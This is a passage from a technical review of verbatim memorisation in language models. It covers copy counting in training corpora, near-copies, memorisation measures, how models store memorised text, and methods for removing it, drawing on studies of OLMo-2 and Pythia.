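The usual tool for counting exact copies of a text is a suffix array, which lists every position in a corpus in dictionary order of the text that starts there. All the places where "It is a truth universally acknowledged" begins are therefore next to each other in the list. A program can find the first and last of these places by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. The number of entries from the first to the last is the number of exact copies.

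Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used a public index of this kind to count how often sentences occur in OLMo-mix-1124, the main training data of the OLMo-2 language models, and in the Pile, the training data of the Pythia models. A sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about 100 times in OLMo-mix and about ten times in the Pile, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared five times in OLMo-mix and 14 times in the Pile. Across 747 sentences from six novels, the rank correlation between the two counts was only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order in both corpora. A sentence that is rare in one web corpus may therefore be common in another.

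These counts are minimums. If a website reprints a sentence with curly quotation marks or a line break in a different place, the tokens change and the index misses the copy. The OLMo-2 models also finish their training on a separate mixture of text that the index does not cover. One of Nik Khah's samples contained 634 sentences from the middle of the novels, and 49 of them had a count of zero in OLMo-mix, although the novels are in the corpus.

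The count also depends on passage length. Nik Khah extended twelve passages word by word, from six words to 40. Most kept the same count throughout, because the corpus contains whole copies of the books. A few dropped to a tenth of their earlier count or less after about 25 words, where formatting differences began to matter, and one reached zero within ten words. Paragraphs of 140 words usually had a count of zero, so a search can find dozens of copies of a sentence but none of the paragraph around it.

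### How much a near-copy contributes

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how much near-copies add to memorisation. They generated 100 sequences of 100 tokens and inserted ten versions of each into one of 100 out-of-copyright books. One version was the original, and the other nine had some tokens replaced at random positions. They then trained an existing model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books for one pass.

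Memorisation was measured by how well the model's loss, its average error in predicting each token, distinguished the 100 originals from 100 similar unseen sequences. Each loss was divided by another model's loss on the same sequence, because some sequences are easier to predict than others. The score, known as AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen training sequence has a lower adjusted loss than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

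| Versions in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| The original only | 0.59 |
| The original and nine copies with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| The original and nine copies with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original and nine exact copies | 0.90 |

Nine copies, each with four changes, had almost the same effect as nine exact copies. Copies with about a third of their tokens replaced still helped the model memorise the original. The absolute scores depend heavily on the learning rate, so comparing rows is more informative than looking at any single value.

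The group later estimated that a copy with 10% of its content changed has 60% to 80% of the effect of an exact copy (Imperial College London, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, 2026). A rate of 0.8 is therefore the upper end of the range for lightly edited text, and the rate falls with heavier editing.

Suppose that a shop's returns policy is 100 tokens long and occurs once in a corpus, but 20 other shops use the same template with ten tokens changed. Each altered version contributes 0.6 to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, so if the contributions add up, the 20 versions are equivalent to 12 to 16 exact copies. The policy would then be about as easy to memorise as a passage that occurs 13 to 17 times, although its count in the index is one.

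The calculation also treats every token alike, which is reasonable for the experiment but less so for the web. Shilov and colleagues changed tokens at different positions in each copy, so each token of the original also appeared in most of the other versions. The 20 shops, however, would all change the same ten tokens, such as the shop's name and telephone number. The model would be trained on the other 90 tokens 21 times but on this shop's telephone number only once, so it could learn to reproduce nearly all of the policy and still get the number wrong.

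Near-copies are common in web text. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the sequences they examined that occur more than once in the Pile also had a near-copy with at most four tokens replaced. About 10% had as many near-copies as exact copies. Sequences that occur only once may have fewer near-copies, since pages that nobody copies exactly may also be imitated less. But the finding complicates any experiment that relates memorisation to natural duplicates, because some of the memorisation attributed to exact copies may come from near-copies.

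Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, leaves some repetition in the corpus. Many developers remove exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, but a near-copy with a few scattered changes can escape. Some also compare whole documents approximately, but that can miss a paragraph shared by two otherwise different pages. Comparing wording would not find documents that express the same meaning in different words, such as translations. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that such documents act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable.

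### Reciting a passage after its deletion

A model's word-for-word completion of a long and unusual passage does not prove that the passage was in its training data. Liu and colleagues removed exact copies of passages from the training data and retrained their models, which still completed up to 40% of those passages. The original models had about 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters and trained on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. The team gave each one the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases where it produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model did this for 76,648 passages and the largest for 175,813.

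The retrained models could still complete roughly the same share of passages at every model size. For the model with 1.6 billion parameters, which had originally completed 151,598 passages, 40% would be about 60,000. None of these passages appeared verbatim in the new training data.

The deletion missed near-copies that differed by as little as one of the 50 tokens. Many of the surviving passages were meaningful text, such as famous quotations. When stricter filters also removed partial matches, the passages the new models could still complete were increasingly simple patterns. An older model trained on other data could complete a larger share of these, which suggests they required little or no memory of the deleted text.

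Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment in a larger training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, and ran ten experiments at once by altering 1.8% of the data. The model completed 74.4% of the test passages exactly, although none had appeared in its training data in that form. This is much higher than 40%, but the share depends on which passages the experimenters choose and what they leave in the data, so the difference does not show that the effect grows with scale. The ten experiments could also have affected one another, but Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for this and found the interactions negligible.

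Exact completion of a long, unpredictable passage is therefore good evidence that the model trained on something very similar. It does not show that the exact passage was in the corpus, let alone that the model memorised it from a single page. A model could learn the returns policy's shared wording from the other 20 shops and recite most of the policy without training on that particular page.

### Comparing a model with the best prediction possible without the passage

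A fairer measure would give a model no credit for words that it could have learned to predict from other pages. Counterfactual memorisation does this by comparing models trained with and without a passage. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter version that they call contextual memorisation. It counts only what exceeds the best prediction that a model ever achieves without training on the passage:

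contextual memorisation = (lowest loss without the passage − current loss with it) / lowest loss without the passage

If the result is negative, the score is zero. The counterfactual score in their paper has the same form, but it uses the other model's loss at the same stage of training. The two scores differ because, when a model trains repeatedly on a small dataset, its loss on unseen text falls while it learns the language, then rises once it mainly memorises its training examples. The table shows an invented case in which the lowest loss without the passage is 2.0.

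| Passes over the data | Loss without the passage | Loss with the passage | Counterfactual score | Contextual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

After two passes, training on the passage already makes a difference, but a model trained without it would soon do better than 2.3 just by learning more of the language. After ten passes, the counterfactual score is partly due to the model trained without the passage getting worse. The contextual score is never higher than the counterfactual score and never becomes positive earlier.

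Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 models with 0.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, mainly on artificial languages with known grammars. In one experiment, they trained Mistral-7B on strings of different frequencies. If a string counts as memorised once its loss falls below a fixed value, the model memorised the most frequent of three strings first, after six passes, and the rarest last, after twelve. By the contextual and counterfactual criteria, it memorised the rarest first. A frequent string shares more grammatical rules with the other strings, so a model can predict it fairly well without having seen it, and has to predict it even better before these two criteria count it as memorised.

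The measures also disagreed about the effect of more data. When Ghosh and colleagues increased the training set from 16 strings to 1,024, the share of strings whose loss was below the fixed threshold rose, but contextual memorisation fell because the models had learned the language better. The order in which models memorise strings varied between the artificial languages, so the reversal does not hold in general. The measures also disagreed on text in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali.

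Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a model cannot learn a language as well as possible without memorising some strings. When test loss was lowest, nearly all the training strings in their more varied language and many in the more repetitive one had a positive contextual score. This shows that memorisation accompanied good learning, which is weaker than Feldman's claim that avoiding memorisation reduces accuracy. At least some of the memorisation was unnecessary, because when Ghosh and colleagues skipped strings the model already predicted well, contextual memorisation fell and average test loss stayed about the same or improved.

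On web text, the returns policy would have a low contextual score, because the lowest loss a model reaches without training on that page is already close to zero for the wording it shares with other pages. The stock-options notice similarly had a low counterfactual score because it had many near-copies. Most of the policy's remaining score would come from details such as the telephone number.

Measuring this properly for a large model requires at least one more training run, which few people could afford. Ghosh and colleagues avoid most of the retraining by substituting unseen strings of the same frequency, which works because they know the frequencies. For a web page, nobody knows which texts would be the right substitutes. The distinction between the two scores may also matter less for web pages. A model that goes through its data only once seldom gets worse at unseen text, so its lowest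 loss on a passage it wasn't trained on is usually close to its final loss on that passage.

### What one exposure leaves behind

A model usually cannot recite an ordinary passage after seeing it once. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that none exactly recalled 50 tokens from book passages they had seen fewer than eight times. A single exposure can still make the model assign the passage a slightly higher probability.

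In the OLMo-2 retraining, Bordt and Pawelczyk tracked the probability that the model gave to particular batches of training text. A batch's probability jumped immediately after the model trained on it, then lost much of that gain as training continued. This replicated the finding of an earlier study. A single exposure therefore has an effect, but a model that trained on a page early on may retain little of it by the end.

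The remaining effect can be detectable across many texts even when it is too small to detect in any one of them. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, describes a test of whether one language model descends from another. The test correlates the order of the first model's training texts with the probabilities that the second model assigns to them, and it works even if the second model has since been fine-tuned. A correlation of only 0.01, for example, would be useless for judging a single text, but across a million texts it would be about ten times the margin expected from chance.

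Some researchers make the stronger claim that a model can store a complex passage after one exposure even though it cannot recite the passage. They say that later training adds something like random noise to the model without erasing what it stored, and that an unusually low loss can show that the passage is still there. This is possible in principle, since one model in the capacity experiments with random strings memorised some new strings after a single exposure. But a low loss on a web passage could equally come from near-copies or predictable wording, so it is convincing evidence only when compared with the loss of a model that never trained on the passage or its near-copies.

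In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) train models on a mixture of the ordinary loss and a sharpened version, which puts more pressure on the model to be confident about each training token. As the weight of the sharpened part rose from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.6, the average loss on the final part of natural sequences that occur exactly once in the training corpus fell from 3.42 to 3.18 and then 2.94. They take this as evidence that stronger pressure to memorise also affects text seen only once.

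Every model in the experiment saw the sequences once and only the training method changed, so the experiment does not measure the effect of one exposure. It also has no matching set of unseen sequences, so the lower loss could mean that the new method made the models better at predicting text in general. The paper's main evidence against this is that accuracy on unseen multiple-choice questions hardly changed, but accuracy can stay the same while loss falls.

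Another of their results makes the interpretation less certain. They measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about each token, on seen and unseen examples from SWAG, a test of everyday reasoning. The advantage of the seen examples shrank from 5.70 to 0.58 as the sharpened part took over completely. They read the smaller gap as stronger memorisation, but one would normally expect memorisation to widen the gap.

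### Loss on sentences with known numbers of copies

Nik Khah used the counts from OLMo-mix to test whether a model's loss reveals how many times it has seen a sentence. For comparison, most of the unseen sentences were training sentences with one word replaced by a near-synonym, such as "house" by "cottage", that the index could not find in the corpus. The results for OLMo-2 1B were:

| Exact copies in OLMo-mix | AUC |
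|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.66 |
| 10–99 | 0.59 |
| 100–999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines (median about 1,200) | 0.83 |

The score did not rise as the number of copies increased from one to 999. It was highest for the rarest sentences, though the differences were within the margin of error. If memorisation explained the scores above 0.5, sentences with hundreds of copies should have scored highest.

Most of the apparent success in detecting training data probably comes from the original writers' choice of words. Jane Austen's phrase "quite a week", for example, suits its sentence better than "rather a week". The original sentence had a lower loss than its edited version in more than 90% of pairs, by about 0.4 nats per token, which makes each original token about 1.5 times as probable on average. In the two smaller models (1 billion and 7 billion parameters), this gap did not grow with the number of copies.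 A test that compared each sentence with its edited version would therefore appear to detect training data very well, with a score above 0.9, and it would do equally well on sentences the model had seen once.

The edited sentences are also imperfect controls because each is a near-copy of a sentence in the training data. If the model has memorised the original, it will also predict most of the edited version well, so the comparison could miss some real memorisation.

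To avoid comparing different sentences, a second design by Nik Khah gave the same sentence to an OLMo-2 model and a Pythia model and subtracted one loss from the other. If exposure matters, OLMo-2's loss should be lower relative to Pythia's on sentences that are more common in OLMo-2's corpus relative to Pythia's. Nik Khah made the comparison within each novel, because one model family might predict Melville better than the other for reasons unrelated to the number of copies.

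Among the 747 sentences, the rank correlation between the number of copies and the difference in the two models' losses was −0.084 for the models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.065 for those with about 13 billion. Chance would produce correlations at least this strong about 1.6% and 6.7% of the time, respectively. A negative correlation is expected, because more copies should mean a lower loss, but even the stronger one accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the difference.

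The true relation is probably somewhat stronger than measured. Exact counts miss altered copies, and these errors weaken the correlation. Nik Khah also ran the larger models at reduced numerical precision so that they would fit on the available hardware, and this adds noise. Still, if the loss on a sentence with 100 copies is hardly distinguishable from the loss on one with ten, a single extra copy is unlikely to make a visible difference to the loss on one sentence.

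The clearer signal for famous lines is hard to interpret, because famous sentences are common in both corpora and have other properties that may make them easy to predict. All twelve lines were more common in OLMo-mix, so the same-sentence comparison could not separate exposure from fame. Replacing the edited controls with newly written modern sentences raised the score from 0.83 to 0.94 with the same famous lines and model.

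The effect of model size is better evidence that memory contributes. On the same sentences, the gap between the famous lines and their edited versions grew from 0.55 nats in the smallest OLMo-2 model to 0.79 and 0.93 in the larger ones. Larger models generally memorise more, and the gap for ordinary sentences did not grow as much. But with only twelve lines, this evidence is suggestive at best. All the sentences were English literary prose, so the results may not apply to unusual strings such as names and telephone numbers, where one exposure could matter more.

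### Singletons in the theorem and on the web

A web passage with an exact count of one usually has similar passages elsewhere in the training set, but a singleton in Feldman's theorem has none. The returns policy belongs to a group of 21 very similar texts, so under the theorem most of its wording would count as an example of a kind seen 21 times. In the Zipf example with 50,000 kinds, the expected frequency of such a kind is about 20/n, more than 40 times that of a singleton. A model should therefore learn the shared wording long before it stores anything seen only once. Its ability to recite the policy is not evidence for or against a need to memorise singletons.

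The telephone number is closer to a singleton in Feldman's sense, because it appears once and no other page helps to predict it. Storing it improves later predictions only if the same number comes up again, and a large language model has room for very few such details. A fact that appears once in a particular sentence can also appear dozens of times in other words, as in the artificial biographies with varied wording, so an exact count of one can understate the model's exposure to it.

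Counting only exact copies can thus make a page's shared wording look rarer than it is, while counting near-copies as well can make its unique details look more common than they are. To test the theory on web text, researchers would need to group texts by whether learning one helps the model predict another, so the groups would depend on the model. A French translation of the returns policy may be unrelated text to a small model but another copy to a model that can process both languages. Kazdan and colleagues describe this effect. The same corpus may therefore contain fewer true singletons for a more capable model. Random strings avoid this problem because learning one does not help the model predict another.

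## How language models store memorised text

Researchers can avoid much of the trouble of counting copies in a web corpus by adding new passages to the training data. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) did this with Pythia models in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from news reports, encyclopedia articles, novels, research papers and computer code published after the Pile's cut-off date, and checked that none shared more than 50 characters with the Pile. They also shuffled the tokens of each passage to make a second set with the same vocabulary but almost no structure. This gave them one set that resembles ordinary web text and another that is close to the random strings of the capacity experiments.

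Researchers trained two models, a control and a treatment, from the same saved copy of Pythia. Both saw the same data, except that the treatment model's data also included some passages at a fixed frequency, such as once every 10,000 or 50,000 examples. The control model shows what the treatment model would have predicted without those passages. The researchers measured memorisation as the longest stretch of a passage, up to 64 tokens, that a model reproduced exactly when prompted with any of many openings.

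### Natural and shuffled passages

Models usually reproduced longer stretches of the natural passages than of the shuffled ones. The difference was smaller when the passages occurred more often, and it was reversed in one case, a copy of the 2.8-billion-parameter model saved early in training. Copies saved later in Pythia's training memorised longer stretches of both kinds. The 2.8-billion-parameter model memorised more after 20 exposures than the 160-million-parameter model did after 40.

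A natural passage is probably easier to memorise than a shuffled one because the model has less to store. Fifty tokens of ordinary text might take 150 bits, compared with 500 for shuffled text at 10 bits per token. Huang and colleagues found that the models' uncertainty about memorised shuffled passages fell faster during training. A model may therefore learn more information about a shuffled passage and still reproduce less of it.

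### Apparent memorisation after one exposure

To choose realistic frequencies, Huang and colleagues estimated how often text that Pythia had already memorised occurs in its corpus. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 94% of the memorised sequences occurred at least once per 5 million examples, which is roughly 20 or more times in the full corpus of about 98 million examples. The estimate is coarse because they searched a sample of about 10 million examples, where a sequence at that minimum frequency would appear only about twice.

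They then read the other 6%, roughly 150 sequences. More than half were templates, such as computer code whose variable names were already in the prompt. Others were patterns, such as lists of numbers, or common texts, including a Bible verse, with different spacing or punctuation. Some combined familiar parts, such as medical abbreviations and their full names. In the examples they publish, a copy of the model saved before the sequence appeared in training could already produce it or something very similar.

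They also tested single exposures by putting one passage in the first batch of a training run and continuing for 200 steps. With 128 examples per batch, the largest model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of a natural passage and 5 of a shuffled one, and it could probably have predicted some of those 12 anyway. Smaller batches gave longer stretches because each passage had more influence on the update. In Pythia's real training, a passage of this length makes up about one part in 9,400 of a batch, compared with one part in 128 here, and the learning rate was about half as high.

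Huang and colleagues conclude that memorisation after one exposure is probably an illusion. The evidence strongly supports this conclusion for the recitation of arbitrary passages by models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. It does not rule out that one exposure leaves fainter traces, and it does not cover larger models or models trained at length on random strings, such as Nguyen and colleagues'.

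### From the opening to the rest of the passage

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model that reads the opening of a memorised passage encodes everything that follows in one internal state. They replaced the model's internal activity at one token of the opening, in one layer, with activity from an unrelated text. If a single state held the whole passage, replacing it would change every later token, but many stayed the same. A closing bracket, for instance, depended on the opening bracket just before it, as it would in text the model had never seen.

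Tokens that depended on the opening mostly depended on the middle layers, which represent more abstract properties than the exact words. The 6.9-billion-parameter model could complete the first sentence of a Harry Potter novel even when the prompt changed the Dursleys' address to number ten or to Oak Street, but not when it changed their name to Kingsley. The test damages one place at a time, so it can miss information that the model stores in several places.

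The control model, which had not trained on the passages, correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens. For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues copied internal activity into the control model from the treatment model, which had trained on the passages. Copying the last layer's activity made the control model produce the next memorised token 85% of the time, but almost no copying of internal activity made it produce four in a row.

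They then gave individual layers of the control model the input that the corresponding layers received in the treatment model, and let them process it with their own weights. In most layers, this achieved more than half the effect of copying the treatment model's output. These layers could therefore perform much of the computation needed for recitation with weights that had never trained on the passages. The figure was only about 30% in a few of the lower layers, which are the most likely places for the stored information.

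The feed-forward layers seem to store most of the memorised text. When Huang and colleagues froze the attention layers of the smallest model, it still memorised about 40 tokens of passages that occurred once every 10,000 examples, about 80% of what it memorised when all its weights could change. When passages occurred once every 50,000 examples, it memorised none of their text verbatim, so a model with frozen attention layers can memorise a passage verbatim only when it occurs often.

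### Splitting one training step into its causes

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) follow memorisation through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they chose 128 passages of 64 tokens each, split into four equal groups. "Recited" passages are memorised and occur more than five times in the corpus, while "recollected" ones are memorised and occur at most five times. The two control groups contain passages with similar numbers of copies that the final model has not memorised.

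At each saved copy of the model, they simulated one training step on a batch that included the chosen passages. The step changes the loss on a passage x, and this change is the sum of separate contributions from every training sequence in the batch and from weight decay. Each contribution has the form

contribution = −(sensitivity of x) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

The sensitivity is the length of the gradient of x's loss, averaged along the path from the old parameters to the new ones. The size is how far this part of the update moves the parameters. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between that movement and the negative of the averaged gradient. This part of the update lowers the loss on x if the alignment is positive, raises it if the alignment is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the alignment is zero.

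In Pythia-1B, a passage's alignment with the update made when it occurred in training was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for controls. If sensitivity and update size were equal, one exposure would lower the loss on a recited passage about twice as much as on a control.

The sum is exact for a real training step, but Eichin and colleagues approximated these steps because Pythia's developers did not release the optimiser's records. They left out momentum (the part of an update carried over from earlier steps) and estimated how the optimiser rescales each gradient.

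### How much Pythia memorises early

In Pythia-1B, the average loss on recited passages diverged from the loss on control passages by step 256. The loss on recollected passages did so by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model's most likely next token was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages. Nearly half of the passages were fully extractable by about the middle of training.

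The 80% figure overstates early memorisation, since the model already predicted more than 40% of the control tokens correctly. Exact copies also explain little of the early advantage for recollected passages. Pythia trains on 1,024 sequences per step, which covers about 1% of its corpus by step 1,000. A passage with five copies has about a 5% chance of appearing by then, and about a 42% chance by step 10,000. Most of the early advantage must therefore come from near-copies or predictable wording, as in the rare sequences that Huang and colleagues read.

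Pythia's score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at around step 10,000, so Eichin and colleagues suggest that memorisation develops alongside generalisation or even before it. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) found the reverse order with artificial grammars in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*. They trained small transformers on strings of six tokens. Encoding a string takes 35.4 bits with uniform guessing and 20.9 bits with perfect knowledge of the grammar, so any shorter code must come from memory of particular strings. At first, the code lengths of training strings and new strings fell together towards 20.9 bits. The larger models went below 20.9 bits on the training strings only later, while they became worse at the new ones.

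The two results may conflict less than they seem. Nobody knows the equivalent of 20.9 bits for a passage of web text, so some of what looks like early memorisation in Pythia may be early generalisation. Some passages also appear hundreds of times in web text, and a model could memorise these before it has learned much grammar.

### Forgetting, and the 32-token test

From about step 256, updates from other training data tended to raise the loss on recited passages, as did weight decay. For recollected passages, the average alignment with other training data was close to zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that a model must be trained on recited passages repeatedly because other training keeps overwriting them, mainly in the lower layers, while recollected passages are retained with little repetition. These effects were weaker in larger models, consistent with earlier evidence that larger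 models forget less.

They infer forgetting from the direction of the updates and do not count the passages a model loses. Their explanation of the recollected passages is also uncertain. If the model predicts such a passage largely from near-copies and common wording, there is little reason to expect training on other data to weaken that prediction.

Their measurements help identify which passages a model will memorise. For Pythia-1B at step 10,000, a simple classifier that used only the loss was right for 84.4% of the 128 passages. Adding the measurements raised this to 90.6%, or about eight more passages. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 88.3%.

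The study also casts doubt on the usual test of memorisation, in which a model must reproduce 32 tokens exactly from the preceding 32. When Eichin and colleagues repeated the test, 10% to 20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised failed. The model still predicted nearly all the tokens in these passages, and the team suspects that tiny numerical differences between computers caused the failures. One wrong token is enough to fail, so a passage can move from "memorised" to "not memorised" although the model has hardly changed. For the same reason, the test detects memorisation later than token-by-token measures do.

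### Deleting natural stories and random strings

If a model recites memorised text partly by using its general knowledge of language, deleting that text from the model should damage that knowledge. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) compared two kinds of memorised text in models trained on simple children's stories. One model was trained on 100 ordinary stories and another on 100 stories with strings of random tokens attached, each repeated 128 times. Both were also trained on 20,000 stories that occurred once.

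Researchers used two standard methods to find and delete the neurons most responsible for the repeated text. With both methods, deleting natural stories harmed the model's predictions on new stories more than deleting random strings did. The better method removed the random strings effectively with little harm to those predictions, but it left much of the memorised natural text in place.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified linear network that can store a passage either in directions it already uses for general patterns or in separate ones. They prove that, under their assumptions, training's tendency towards small weights keeps it from reaching the fully separate solution. A similar tendency favoured the rule over the stored answers in the modular arithmetic networks.

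Separating memorised text from general language ability during training did not work well either. When one group of neurons could learn only from repeated text and the others only from the remaining text, the model predicted new stories less well. Deleting the first group made its predictions even worse, because the other neurons had adapted to that group's presence.

Ghosal and colleagues designed "memorisation sinks". In their main small-scale test, 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer were active for every text. Each text also activated its own fixed subset of the other 30%, and the researchers deleted that entire 30% after training. Updates from other texts changed a given subset less often than they changed the shared neurons, so details of a repeated text accumulated in its subset. After the deletion, the loss on the repeated stories rose to about 66% of its level in a model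 that had not memorised them, and predictions on new stories were about as good as after ordinary training.

In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. This shows that designers can arrange in advance for a model to keep much of its memorised text separate from its general ability. The method needs labels that identify copies of the same text. It tolerated errors in 10% of the labels but worked much worse with errors in 50%. Label errors could be a problem with web text, where many copies are inexact.

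### Separating weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a way to remove much memorised text from ordinary models without a list of what to remove. Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, some directions are very sharply curved, because a small change to the weights stops the model from reproducing the passage. But these directions differ from one passage to another, so they look flat when curvature is averaged over a large amount of text. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one passage in 1,000 and zero for the rest has an average of 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1.

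To estimate the average curvature of a weight matrix, Merullo and colleagues recorded the activity entering it and the gradients leaving it over about 20 million tokens. They then paired the main directions of the gradients with those of the activity. The curvature of a pair is approximately λᵢ × μⱼ, where λᵢ and μⱼ are the strengths of the gradient and activity directions. In three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, they kept the pairs with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and set the rest of the matrix to zero.

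Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of both a set of memorised web passages and a set of historical quotations. Afterwards it could recite 3.4% of the passages and 16.1% of the quotations. After a rival method that trains on examples of the text to be removed, the model could still recite 6.0% of the passages and 60% of the quotations, which were not among those examples. The edit raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, meaning that the correct token became about 17% less probable on average.

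The cost was much higher for some abilities than for others:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for the chief executives of companies but hardly changed for the largest cities of countries. The ranking of facts by frequency is approximate because it comes from an earlier model with different training data.

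The damage to arithmetic does not prove that the model had memorised its sums, because a precise method of addition would also have low average curvature if few texts used it. The edit therefore removes directions that the model seldom needs, which can include those it uses to recite a passage, recall a rare fact or apply a narrow rule.

The separation was cleaner in an image network trained on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the pictures. After a similar edit, the network reproduced only 3.5% of the wrong labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled pictures. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. This resembles the modular arithmetic network, in which deleting some neurons removed the wrong answers and left the rule intact.

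### Why some deletions look easy

Eichin and colleagues also stopped Pythia-1B from reciting any of their 64 memorised passages by setting to zero about one in 50,000 of its parameters, choosing those that had contributed most to memorising the passages. This raised the loss on the control passages by less than 0.1. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, zeroing a single attention head in the first layer was nearly as effective, leaving six of the 64 passages extractable in the case they describe, but it raised the loss on the control passages by about 0.25.

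These results may be consistent with Huang and colleagues' argument that memorised text is too closely tied to general ability to isolate, because a model can lose the ability to recite a passage while keeping most of the information about it. If every recitation depends on one attention head that reads the opening, removing that head stops them all, wherever the passages are stored. This would also explain how a model with frozen attention layers could memorise new text. In models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, Eichin and colleagues found no single head with this effect.

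After a model has been edited to remove memorised text, changing the prompt can bring back some of that text. Huang and colleagues applied three existing deletion methods to a small model, then shifted the prompt along the passage or replaced single words. After the first method, the longest correct continuation grew from 19 tokens to 35 with shifted prompts and 31 with replaced words. Some of the increase comes from taking the best result from about 1,000 prompts per passage. In a similar test of the curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues, the longest match grew from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They do not claim to have erased the passages, and expect that further training could restore some of them.

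Average loss can also change little when general ability is damaged. The curvature edit raised it by only about 0.18, but the model lost about a third of its accuracy in mathematics. Eichin and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues judged the harm from their deletions mainly by the loss on ordinary text, so they could have missed similar damage. Eichin and colleagues also tested their deletions on the same passages they had used to choose the parameters, so their results do not show that other memorised text would disappear too.

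### Data-point features in language models

In the toy network, an example needed several repetitions to keep its own direction alongside the general features, and repetition matters in language models too. The curvature results also fit the idea that different passages depend on different directions. But Merullo and colleagues inferred this from averages and from earlier work on single examples, and did not isolate the direction for any one passage. They also studied directions in the weights, whereas a data-point feature is a direction in the activations.

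Huang and colleagues found no single state that produced an entire passage, and activity copied from the treatment model seldom produced more than a token or two. These results do not fit the simplest version of the idea, in which one direction represents a whole passage, but they are compatible with Henighan and colleagues' weaker suggestion that each feature only helps to predict the next token.

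Experiments with random text give mixed evidence on whether language models store examples as the toy network does. Models usually recited less of shuffled passages than of natural ones, whereas the toy network most easily stored examples with little in common. But Ghosal and colleagues found random strings easier to delete than natural stories, as one would expect if the strings had their own directions. Data-point features may therefore describe how models store random strings, such as passwords, better than how they store natural text, such as stories.

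Several predictions appear to be untested in language models: that the activity for stored passages forms regular shapes like the toy network's polygons, that the number of repetitions needed to memorise a passage grows in proportion to dataset size, and that repeated passages displace general features. Ghosal and colleagues found that repeating stories improved predictions on new stories, but this does not rule out the last prediction, because the repetition also gave the model more practice with a rare kind of text.

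Huang and colleagues' paired models would allow a direct search for data-point features. A researcher could look for a direction that is active only for one inserted passage in the treatment model, then check that the control model has no such direction. The search would have to use the models' own activations, not a transcoder's.
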